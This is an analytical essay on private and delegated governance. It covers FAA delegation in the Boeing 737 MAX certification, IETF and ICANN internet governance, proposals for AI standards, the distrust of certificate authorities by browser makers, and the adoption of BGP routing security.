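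In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights seldom meet, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far. It could activate repeatedly and relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

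Some people at Boeing had noticed the dangers. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, whereas federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four, and found the result "catastrophic". In December 2015 an engineer who was also one of the FAA's representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. The engineer raised another concern in June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations. Boeing made small adjustments but decided that the problem did not violate any real requirement. That month a colleague wrongly assured one of the representatives' advisers that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty.

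Nobody passed the simulator result or the engineer's concerns to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it.

### What the FAA did not know

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an FAA representative at Boeing approved the plan.

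Boeing replied to the House Transportation Committee that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS and had described it as new. It also said that FAA staff had observed the stronger version on test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information. But the details went to different offices, and nobody at the agency put them together.

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The pilot who had made the request was the only person prosecuted, and a jury acquitted him.

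At first the FAA reserved the right to approve the most important documents. These were two safety analyses covering MCAS, one for the stabiliser and one for the flight-control computer. In December 2016 the FAA accepted Boeing's stabiliser analysis and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the flight-control computer analysis because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the redesign of MCAS, so the FAA office that oversaw the company delegated both approvals without knowing how powerful the system had become. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

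FAA certification also produces "issue papers" on unusual features of a design. The MAX had 88, but none dealt with MCAS. A panel of experts from several countries' regulators concluded that the FAA would probably have required one if its engineers had fully understood the system. The panel thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

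On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day the fault returned on the same aircraft with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing learned of the redesign only after the crash.

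On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Maintenance mistakes may have contributed to the first crash, but a safe design would not have allowed one faulty sensor to cause either crash.

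### How far delegation was to blame

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions about what the FAA did not know. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the agency had significantly misunderstood MCAS and that it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would therefore probably not have prevented the crashes.

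Defenders of delegation point to the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In May 2019, after both MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told foreign regulators that there had been one death in 90 million flights. His figure left out the crashes because the airlines were foreign, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Most airliners in American fleets during those years also had designs that the FAA approved before ODA was fully in place. The record is therefore better evidence for the older form of delegation than for the present one.

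Boeing also developed the 787 under ODA, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission. Two groundings are too few to show that ODA made new designs more dangerous. The FAA might have overlooked the same faults if it had done all the work itself.

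The arguments for delegation based on expertise and volume are stronger. Without delegation, the FAA would have to replace about 1,500 people at Boeing alone, and many of the best candidates would already work there. One of Boeing's representatives also asked the right question about the sensor three years before the first crash. Delegation had put a knowledgeable engineer close to the problem, but the people who dismissed the concern also worked for Boeing.

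Representatives were also under pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later FAA survey, 54 percent of respondents in the agency's certification service thought it did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

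The House Transportation Committee blames regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight. Its best evidence is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Capture is less necessary to explain MCAS, because the FAA's specialists could not object to a redesign they did not know about.

### What the FAA has to do for itself

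*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) classes aviation as an industry in which public bodies are heavily involved in collecting and judging evidence, but the FAA was much less involved with MCAS. The FAA needed to find out for itself what MCAS would do if one sensor failed and how long ordinary pilots would take to respond, though it did not need to repeat all of Boeing's work.

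The FAA needed engineers who understood the whole aircraft and could take delegated work back from the manufacturer when the design changed. Its office overseeing Boeing had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, some of them new to the job. In 2015 the inspector general reported that FAA oversight of delegated work often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors. In 2017 unions representing FAA staff warned that audits done months or years after a finding of compliance were unlikely to catch unsafe features. By then, airlines might be flying many aircraft with the same fault.

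The FAA also has to run critical tests without the manufacturer's influence. While the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it tested in a simulator how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests, which add little if the company can affect how the pilots respond.

Penalties matter too. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. The FAA's power to ground an aircraft is a far greater threat, but the agency can use it to prevent a crash only if it understands the danger beforehand.

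### Reform and Boeing's powers in 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must approve each new representative a company chooses. Before the FAA delegates the safety assessment of a critical feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also protects representatives' right to speak directly to the FAA. The chairman of the House Transportation Committee (2021) urged the FAA to carry out the reforms "without delay".

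These changes address several of the failures over MCAS, but companies still pay the representatives. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against them, but that retaliation could still affect their pay.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel during a repair and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. The fault was in production, not in the design the FAA had certified.

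The accident also showed the limits of returning checks to the government. The FAA had taken full control of airworthiness approvals for the MAX in 2019, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). A government inspector, not a Boeing representative, had therefore cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft. The cabin lining would have hidden the missing bolts from an inspector checking the finished aircraft.

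After the accident the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the cap to 47. It had also taken over approvals for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began making the final checks on both models in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all airworthiness certificates for the two models again. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month review.

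The FAA made its decision partly because its inspectors and Boeing's had been making similar findings. That is good evidence that Boeing's final checks are about as strict as the government's, though Boeing knew the FAA was comparing them. It is weaker evidence that either would catch a hidden fault. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now focus on finding defects earlier in production, which would have been a better way to catch the missing bolts.

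The July decision covers only finished aircraft. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider authority, which includes findings on new designs, for three years from June 2025.

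## The internet: technical standards and domain names

Few laws require anyone to follow the internet's technical standards. A private body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), publishes many of them, and companies follow them so that their products work with everyone else's. Domain names, such as those ending in .com or .org, require more authority because two people cannot have the same name. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, exercises that authority mainly through contracts.

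### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF has no formal members. Anyone can join its discussions by email or attend its meetings, which take place three times a year. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that its working groups could hardly vote, because nobody can say who would be entitled to. Instead, the chair of a group looks for "rough consensus", which depends on whether the group has dealt with the objections to a proposal, not on how many people raised them.

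Suppose a group has to choose between data formats A and B. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, several people will say no, and the same will happen with B. Resnick advises asking who could not live with A, and why. People who merely prefer B will usually give way. But if one person has found a technical fault in A, the group has to consider it, even if everybody else likes A. The group may fix the fault or decide that the fix is not worthwhile. If the chair judges that the group has properly weighed the objection, the work goes ahead, though the objector can appeal.

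By this reasoning, a proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may lack rough consensus if nobody has addressed the five people's objections, while one with five in favour and a hundred against may have it. This makes it harder for a company to win by filling the room with its employees. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum instead of raising hands, to gauge opinion without counting votes. Resnick complained, however, that working groups were increasingly letting majorities win.

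The IETF also wants "running code", meaning software that people have built and tried. In the late 1980s and early 1990s its standards competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had planned in advance with the backing of many governments. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that OSI lost because its design was too complicated and took little account of what users needed.

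Voluntary use works for most internet standards because they are coordination standards, like a common railway gauge. A company that invents its own email format cuts its customers off from other companies' customers, so the IETF doesn't need inspectors to enforce its standards. Engineers who dislike how the IETF works can also leave. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew tired of its slow pace and "endless philosophical rat holes" and helped to found a separate body for web standards.

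### Why IPv6 has spread slowly

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses. The older system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. Its replacement, IPv6, which dates from 1998 according to Tom's Hardware, has 2¹²⁸, more than anyone is likely to need.

On 28 March 2026, the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 hit 50 percent for the first time. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42 percent for April. APNIC, which distributes addresses in Asia and the Pacific, weights each country by its estimated number of internet users, while Google measures only people who use its services. A year earlier, APNIC's *IPv6 capability reaches 50% in the Asia Pacific region* (2025) put the world figure at around 40 percent, with North America at 52 percent and the region that includes Europe and the Middle East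 at only 28 percent.

The southern American railways changed their gauge in two days and then no longer needed the old one. IPv6 is harder to adopt because IPv4 and IPv6 devices cannot communicate directly, and some services still use only IPv4. An internet provider that adds IPv6 therefore has to pay for both systems until nearly everyone else has moved. The railways also had a cartel that could set a date for the change, but nobody can set one for the tens of thousands of networks that make up the internet.

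Network address translation has made the shortage of IPv4 addresses easier to manage by letting many customers share one address. For example, a hypothetical provider with 10 million customers would pay $200 million to buy each of them an address at $20. If twenty customers shared each address, the provider would need only 500,000 addresses, which would cost $10 million. Translation equipment adds some cost and complexity, but it gives the provider much less reason to hurry to adopt IPv6.

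New companies have more reason to start with IPv6, because they have no old network to protect and few IPv4 addresses. APNIC gives the example of Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator. APNIC argues that established providers were sensibly getting full value from equipment they had already bought, so it does not consider the slow spread of IPv6 a failure. But it accepts that a single system would be simpler for everyone. The IETF could not make companies pay to move early to the better standard it offered.

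### The government's part

Private engineers wrote the standards, but the American government paid for much of the early work. According to Vermeer, the Defense Department's research agency funded the first development contracts, and public money also paid for test networks and early versions of the internet's protocols through the 1970s. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation managed a national network, NSFNET. The foundation told its regional networks to seek commercial customers and designed its policies to encourage companies to build their own long-distance networks. It stopped funding NSFNET in 1995, and the infrastructure passed into private hands. The IETF's victory over OSI was therefore not purely a victory of private over public planning, because the IETF's protocols were already running on networks that the American government had paid for.

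The government mostly left technical decisions to the engineers, even when it wanted something different. Vermeer describes how the IETF refused an American request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept communications, arguing that this would weaken security and privacy. Users may well have been better off, but a private body had overruled an elected government on a question of policing.

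The government kept more control over names. A computer looking for a .org address may first have to query a root server to find out where the records for .org are kept. The root servers all use the same master list of endings, called the root zone, so whoever controls that list can add or remove an ending for almost the whole internet. In the 1990s the American government controlled it through contracts with university researchers and a company, Network Solutions. In 1998 the Commerce Department asked for a private non-profit to take over coordinating names and addresses, and ICANN was founded that autumn. The department hired ICANN to do the work, but every change to the root zone still needed the department's approval.

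### Rules made by contract

ICANN cannot pass laws, but it has power through its contracts with registries, which keep the list of names under an ending such as .org, and with registrars, which sell names to the public. A registry that lost its contract could lose its ending, and few people would see a name listed only in a rival root directory. Country endings such as .uk are largely outside this system of contracts.

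Contracts also let ICANN bind people who have never dealt with it. In 1999 it adopted a procedure for trademark disputes, which registrars must include in their agreements with customers. To win, a trademark owner has to show that:

- the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark
- the holder has no legitimate interest in the name
- the holder registered and used it in bad faith, for example to sell it to the trademark owner at a high price.

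One or three private panellists decide the case, usually from written arguments. They can cancel the name or transfer it, but they cannot award damages. A holder who loses can block the transfer by suing within ten business days.

The procedure is much quicker than a lawsuit and works across borders. But the trademark owner chooses which approved organisation will hear the case and usually pays the fee, so organisations competing for business have a reason to favour trademark owners. The right to sue limits this bias only for people who can afford a lawyer.

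Other governments objected to the special role of the United States. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that favours self-governance, writes that this role was central to the disputes around the World Summit on the Information Society, a series of United Nations meetings that began in the early 2000s. In 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its role, as long as no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. The department's contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016, leaving ICANN without a federal supervisor, though still a Californian non-profit. Under ICANN's new bylaws, groups representing companies, users and governments could act together to reject its budget or remove directors.

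### The attempted sale of .org

In 2002 ICANN invited bids to run .org, which many charities use. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, won and set up the non-profit Public Interest Registry (PIR) to run the domain. On 13 November 2019, PIR announced that the Internet Society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion.

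PIR's contract required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) set out the main worries. PIR would become a for-profit company owing $360 million, a debt that would benefit the Internet Society and the investors but not .org's users. In 2018 PIR had received almost $95 million and given away almost $50 million of it, mostly to the Internet Society. The loan was due in five years, and five years of that surplus would come to less than $250 million before interest and tax. PIR would therefore have needed more revenue, lower costs or another loan. PIR's projections showed that it could repay the debt, but ICANN's board considered them speculative.

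Charities had particular reason to fear higher prices because ICANN had removed the limit on what PIR could charge when it renewed PIR's contract in 2019. Becerra (2020), in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, says ICANN had received more than 3,000 comments against this change and six in favour. The IETF also refuses to settle questions by voting, but it can test a disputed design by seeing whether the software works. No technical test can settle a dispute over a price limit, because the limit determines who gets the money.

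The California attorney general's office, which supervises the state's non-profits, began asking ICANN for information about the sale in January 2020. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, urged ICANN in a letter of 15 April to refuse consent. He complained that little was known about Ethos or its plans, and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. The letter arrived hours before the board was due to decide, according to CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California’s Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020). The board postponed its decision and refused consent on 30 April.

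It is hard to know what the board would have done without the letter. ICANN had been asking about the sale since December, and its reasons for refusing went beyond the letter. But the letter changed the legal risks. Until then, the most obvious risk was that PIR would sue ICANN for refusing unreasonably. Now ICANN could also expect legal trouble from California if it approved the sale.

Ethos called the refusal a "dangerous precedent", as Murphy (2020) reports in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*. The Internet Society's president complained that ICANN had taken too long and exceeded its role, according to CircleID (2020).

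The end of federal supervision had left ICANN answerable to one American state, California. The state's attorney general acted as a government backstop, and many .org users welcomed the result. But .org has users all over the world, and only Californians could vote for or against the attorney general.

### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly reviewed the results of the World Summit and made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body with its own staff and funding. Governments, companies and campaign groups discuss policy at the forum, but it still cannot make binding policy. Some developing countries and China had wanted a separate forum for governments alone, but they settled for government talks within the existing forum, with everyone else discussing the results. No country asked for a vote, according to CircleID.

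The Internet Governance Project had wanted the forum to become independent of the UN. It also criticised the final text for not formally recognising the 2016 transition or the role private bodies already play in making internet policy.

ICANN has often been slow to make decisions. In May 2026, six groups that rarely agree, including registries, trademark lawyers and non-commercial users, asked the board to review policy recommendations within six months. One set had been waiting since December 2024. Domain Brief's *Alle GNSO-Gruppen verlangen verbindliche Fristen, das Board lehnt ab* reports that the board refused in August, saying a fixed limit could harm its reviews, and offered regular progress updates instead.

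On 22 October 2026, ICANN's board approved most of a new policy for country domain endings in scripts such as Arabic and Chinese. Domain Brief's *ICANN beschließt Regeln für internationalisierte Länderendungen und lehnt eine Prüfstufe ab* traces the work back to 2020. The board received the proposal in June 2024 and took 28 months to review it. Private bodies may usually act faster than governments, but one that has to satisfy many groups can lose that advantage.

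### Who has a say

Supporters call ICANN's system multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, campaign groups and governments all take part. The Internet Governance Project argues that governments cannot keep public policy to themselves, because nobody can separate it from the technical and commercial decisions that private bodies make. It also credits commercial and private development with at least 90 percent of the growth in access and use that the summit had called for. That estimate is hard to check, and it is better evidence of who built the networks than of who should govern them.

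Mueller and Yoo acknowledge frequent complaints that a few companies, especially registries and registrars, have too much influence over ICANN, but reply that ICANN has kept working despite strong conflicts of interest. However, its survival is weak evidence that people are satisfied with it, because they have no alternative. Web developers could leave the IETF and write their own standards, but a registry that left ICANN would lose most of its customers.

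ICANN has procedures for challenging its decisions, but CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* points out that companies applying to run new generic top-level domains (gTLDs) have won such challenges without getting the domains they wanted.

Poorer countries have little presence. ICANN is now considering applications for new domain name endings, and its *Application Statistics* (2026) show where the applicants came from as of 7 October.

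| Region | Applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 198 | 41% |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 156 | 32% |
| Europe | 111 | 23% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 9 | 2% |
| Africa | 7 | 1% |

These figures partly reflect money and commercial demand, so they are only a rough guide to influence over policy. But developing countries raised a similar concern during the UN negotiations, that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly shape decisions that affect them (Global Partners Digital, 2025). Giving every government a vote would increase developing countries' formal power. It would also strengthen governments that want to censor the internet, and would do little for users whose government does not represent them.

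### The case for AI standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards, though not ideal, are the best available way to govern AI. They compare standards with the regulation governments actually produce. Companies can pay new AI specialists up to $800,000 a year, so public agencies struggle to hire enough experts. Laws can also fall behind the technology. European officials spent more than a year drafting the EU's AI Act assuming that each system would have a particular use, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared.

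Mueller and Yoo also use OSI as a warning against setting standards before anyone knows what works. That advice is harder to follow for AI safety than for networking. Network engineers can try several designs and keep the best, but the public may be harmed while AI companies find out which precautions work. Mueller and Yoo recognise this objection, but reply that a premature standard may give only an illusion of safety.

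A bigger difficulty is that internet companies adopted common standards largely because their products would otherwise have been useless. Mueller and Yoo accept that AI depends much less on worldwide uniformity. Some AI standards would help products work together, but others are safety standards, such as those for reducing bias, which would cost a company money without an immediate return. The success of the IETF is poor evidence that companies would adopt these voluntarily. Even IPv6, which offers its users a technical benefit, is about halfway to full adoption after 28 years.

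Mueller and Yoo expect other pressures to make up for this. Companies may adopt strict standards to avoid new laws, to defend themselves in court or to escape public anger. But the chemical industry faced the same pressures, and its Responsible Care program did not clearly reduce members' pollution. Mueller and Yoo also want governments to make companies keep their promises, police anti-competitive conduct and keep the threat of regulation credible, so their proposal relies on the state for much of its enforcement.

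They also worry about capture. In their example, campaign groups make up 15 percent of a standards body and most of them oppose a proposal. The other 85 percent could still declare a consensus after discussing the objections. Requiring agreement within each group would prevent this but would also let any one group block a standard.

Existing AI standards bodies are less open than the IETF. ISO, whose network standards lost out to the IETF's, now runs one of the most prominent AI standards programmes with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Independent experts and campaign groups have no formal way to take part directly, because participation goes through national standards bodies. ISO also charges 199 Swiss francs for its main standard on managing AI, while IETF standards are free to read.

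## The internet: certificates and routing security

ICANN decides which domain endings exist, but users also need to know that a website belongs to the owner of its name and that their traffic will reach it. Private bodies handle most of the work on both problems. Browser makers check websites' certificates and can drive a careless certificate issuer out of business, but nobody has similar power over the networks that carry the traffic.

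### How a browser checks a website

A website's certificate is a small file that links its domain name to a public key, a number used in encryption. A certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the applicant controls the name and then signs the certificate. When someone visits bank.example, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The browser accepts the site if the name matches, the certificate is in date and the signature leads back to an issuer on the browser's trusted list.

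Any issuer on the list can generally sign a certificate for any site, so a bank that uses a careful issuer is still exposed to careless ones. If a list had 100 issuers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 63 percent. To use a false certificate, an attacker also has to divert the victim's traffic, for example through false routing.

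### Three issuers that lost their place

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed one for google.com. An attacker used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites.

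Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing the certificate issuer DigiNotar from Firefox. DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the breach, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Investigators identified 531, but the intruder had tampered with the records, so there may have been more. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for Dutch public services, because the Dutch government had vouched for them. The government withdrew its assurance within days, and Mozilla ended the exemption. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

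Mozilla had kept Comodo, another issuer that suffered a breach that year, because Comodo reported the breach immediately. If browser makers had removed Comodo too, issuers would have had more reason to hide their mistakes.

Symantec was much harder to remove because it had issued more than 30 percent of all valid certificates in early 2015, and removing it at once would have filled the web with error messages. In January 2017, someone questioned some of its certificates on a public Mozilla forum. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces a message in which Google's Chrome team complained that an initial count of 127 improperly checked certificates had grown to at least 30,000.

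Google therefore proposed a gradual removal and asked for public comments. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set two main deadlines. Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and all certificates issued from its old systems from October 2018. Symantec (2017) announced that it would sell its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a 30 percent stake in DigiCert's business. DigiNotar had gone bankrupt within weeks, whereas Symantec was paid for its certificate business and its customers had over a year to switch.

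Entrust lost browsers' trust without any known attack. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes persistent problems going back to 2020 and disputes with Mozilla and others. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), published hours later, cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. It announced that Chrome would reject any certificate Entrust issued after 11 November 2024 but accept older ones until they expired. Mozilla and Apple set their own cut-off dates, also in November. Entrust's chief executive replied that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

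The Entrust case is the best evidence that browser makers can act before careless work leads to a disaster, which the FAA did not do with the 737 MAX. It is also the case in which Google had the most discretion, because its policy requires each issuer to bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and reasonable people could apply that test differently. Google has since used this power against two more issuers. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

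### The vote on shorter lifetimes

Issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Its *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about a year. All seven members on the browser side voted for it, but it failed because a rule needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes, and they voted 20 to 11 against.

Apple imposed the limit anyway. According to *Apple Limits SSL/TLS Certificate Lifetimes to 398 Days*, an article by the issuer SSL.com, Apple announced soon afterwards that its devices would reject certificates issued from September 2020 onwards if they lasted longer than 398 days. Few websites could accept losing every iPhone user, so the issuers' vote no longer mattered much.

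In the next vote, on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), issuers voted 25 to 0, with five abstentions, to cut the limit on certificate lifetimes in stages to 47 days by March 2029. Six of the 25, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted against the milder proposal in 2019. They may have concluded that a browser maker would impose a limit anyway, and that a vote at least gave them some control over the timetable. Software that renews certificates automatically had also made short lifetimes easier to accept.

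Short lifetimes help because browsers cannot reliably find out whether an issuer has cancelled a certificate. If a website changes hands halfway through a 398-day certificate, the former owner can impersonate it for up to 199 more days. A 47-day certificate reduces that to about 24 days, but websites have to renew about eight times a year. The first reduction took effect in March 2026, and the limit falls to 100 days in March 2027, as SSL.com explains in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

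### How a network can claim another's addresses

Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. The protocol does not itself check whether the announcements are true.

Suppose a bank's network, A, announces a block of 512 addresses, and network X then announces 256 of them as its own. Routers that receive both announcements follow the one for the smaller block, so they send traffic for those 256 addresses to X. According to Ayuda.la's *RPKI in Latin America*, Pakistan Telecom accidentally did this to YouTube in 2008, making it unreachable from much of the world for about two hours.

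In the main defence, Network A publishes a signed record stating that only A may announce the block, and only as a whole. Other networks then compare each announcement with the records and reject any that conflict, which engineers call filtering. This protects only addresses that have a record, and only when other networks filter.

This defence also checks only the network that claims to hold the addresses. X could still pretend to be a neighbour of A passing on A's genuine announcement. A newer kind of record lists which networks may pass on another network's routes, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that only about 0.5 percent of networks had published one.

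### Who benefits from filtering

Suppose a large network, T, connects X to forty smaller networks. If T filters, it does not pass X's false claim on to them, which protects their users and the bank. Suppose also that filtering costs T $100,000 a year, saves T $30,000 in complaints and saves everyone else $500,000. T would lose $70,000 a year by filtering, although society as a whole would gain $430,000.

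A small network has a different problem. If it filters and T does not, it will reject X's claim and send the bank's traffic to T, using A's genuine route. But T has accepted X's claim and hands the traffic to X, so the small network has paid for filtering without making its users safer.

Faulty records also make filtering risky for the networks that do it. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) explains that if an address holder publishes a faulty record, networks that filter will block the holder's genuine traffic. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that such an error knocked all of North Korea's few routes offline. Customers may then blame the network that filters, since the same site still works on networks that don't.

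### How far routing security has spread

The table gives the share of IPv4 routes in each region that matched a signed record in early 2026. The figures come from Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*, and the regions are those served by the registries that hand out addresses.

| Region | Routes matching a record | Change since February 2025, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia | 74.1% | about +2 |
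| Latin America | 66.6% | about +5 |
| Africa | 56.6% | about +18 |
| Asia-Pacific | 55.5% | about +3 |
| North America | 52.5% | about +10 |
| World | 60.3% | about +6 |

About 62 percent of the world's routes had a record, including the 2 percent that conflicted with one. By 26 July 2026 the figure was nearly 66 percent, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, which uses a different count.

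Much of the growth in 2026 came from China. Between April and July, the share of Chinese routes with a record rose from 4 to 81 percent as the national registry published records for the main internet providers. One China Mobile record grew from 69 entries to 19,975. One registry and a few very large companies were able to do this in months, while thousands of separate networks elsewhere had taken years. The speed suggests a coordinated national decision, though Kentik does not identify who made it.

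Large networks matter even more for filtering, because so much traffic crosses them. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle, which carries traffic between continents, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada. Kentik finds that invalid routes now rarely reach more than a third of the internet. The example of network T is therefore incomplete. It leaves out customers who prefer a secure provider and engineers who care about their reputation among their peers.

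Industry norms rely on such motives. Networks that join MANRS, a voluntary programme, promise to follow certain security practices. China Telecom was involved in several large routing errors in the 2010s and joined in late 2020, and Kentik counts no major incident involving a Chinese operator since. That is encouraging, but MANRS may not be the reason, because large incidents were never frequent and other networks were adopting filters in the same years.

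### The American proposal of 2024

The American government tried to speed up adoption. In June 2024 the FCC (2024), the communications regulator, proposed requiring all broadband providers to write plans for securing their routes and nine of the largest to also report data every quarter. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel (2024) noted that China Telecom had misrouted American traffic at least six times. USTelecom, a trade association, thought the plan would put lawyers instead of engineers in charge of security priorities (Communications Daily, 2024). The Biden administration supported reporting rules if they were narrow.

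Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024) notes that the FCC's authority rested mainly on its recent decision to classify broadband as a telecommunications service. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in January 2025, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the routing proposal. In November 2025, under a new chairman, the agency also moved to repeal a separate ruling that required carriers to secure their networks, according to Evotek's *FCC to Rescind Mandatory ISP Network Security Rule, Favors Voluntary Pledges*.

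North American networks signed many more routes in the year after the proposal lost its legal basis. Fear of regulation may have started some of that work. But Africa's share rose faster, and the FCC has no authority there.

### Why browser makers can enforce more

Browser makers are gatekeepers for certificate issuers. Only four (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted on certificate lifetimes in 2025, and an issuer that any of the large ones rejects has little of value to sell. No network has similar power over carriers, because cutting off a careless carrier would also cut the network's own customers off from that carrier's customers.

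Careless issuers are also easier to catch. *F-PKI* (2021) recounts that Google created public logs of certificates after the breaches of 2011, so anyone can now look for certificates that break the rules. False routes are visible too, but they may last only an hour or two, and a hijack can look the same as a typing error. Seeing which networks filter out false routes is even harder. *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025) notes that anyone can download the signed records, but many networks do not strictly enforce them.

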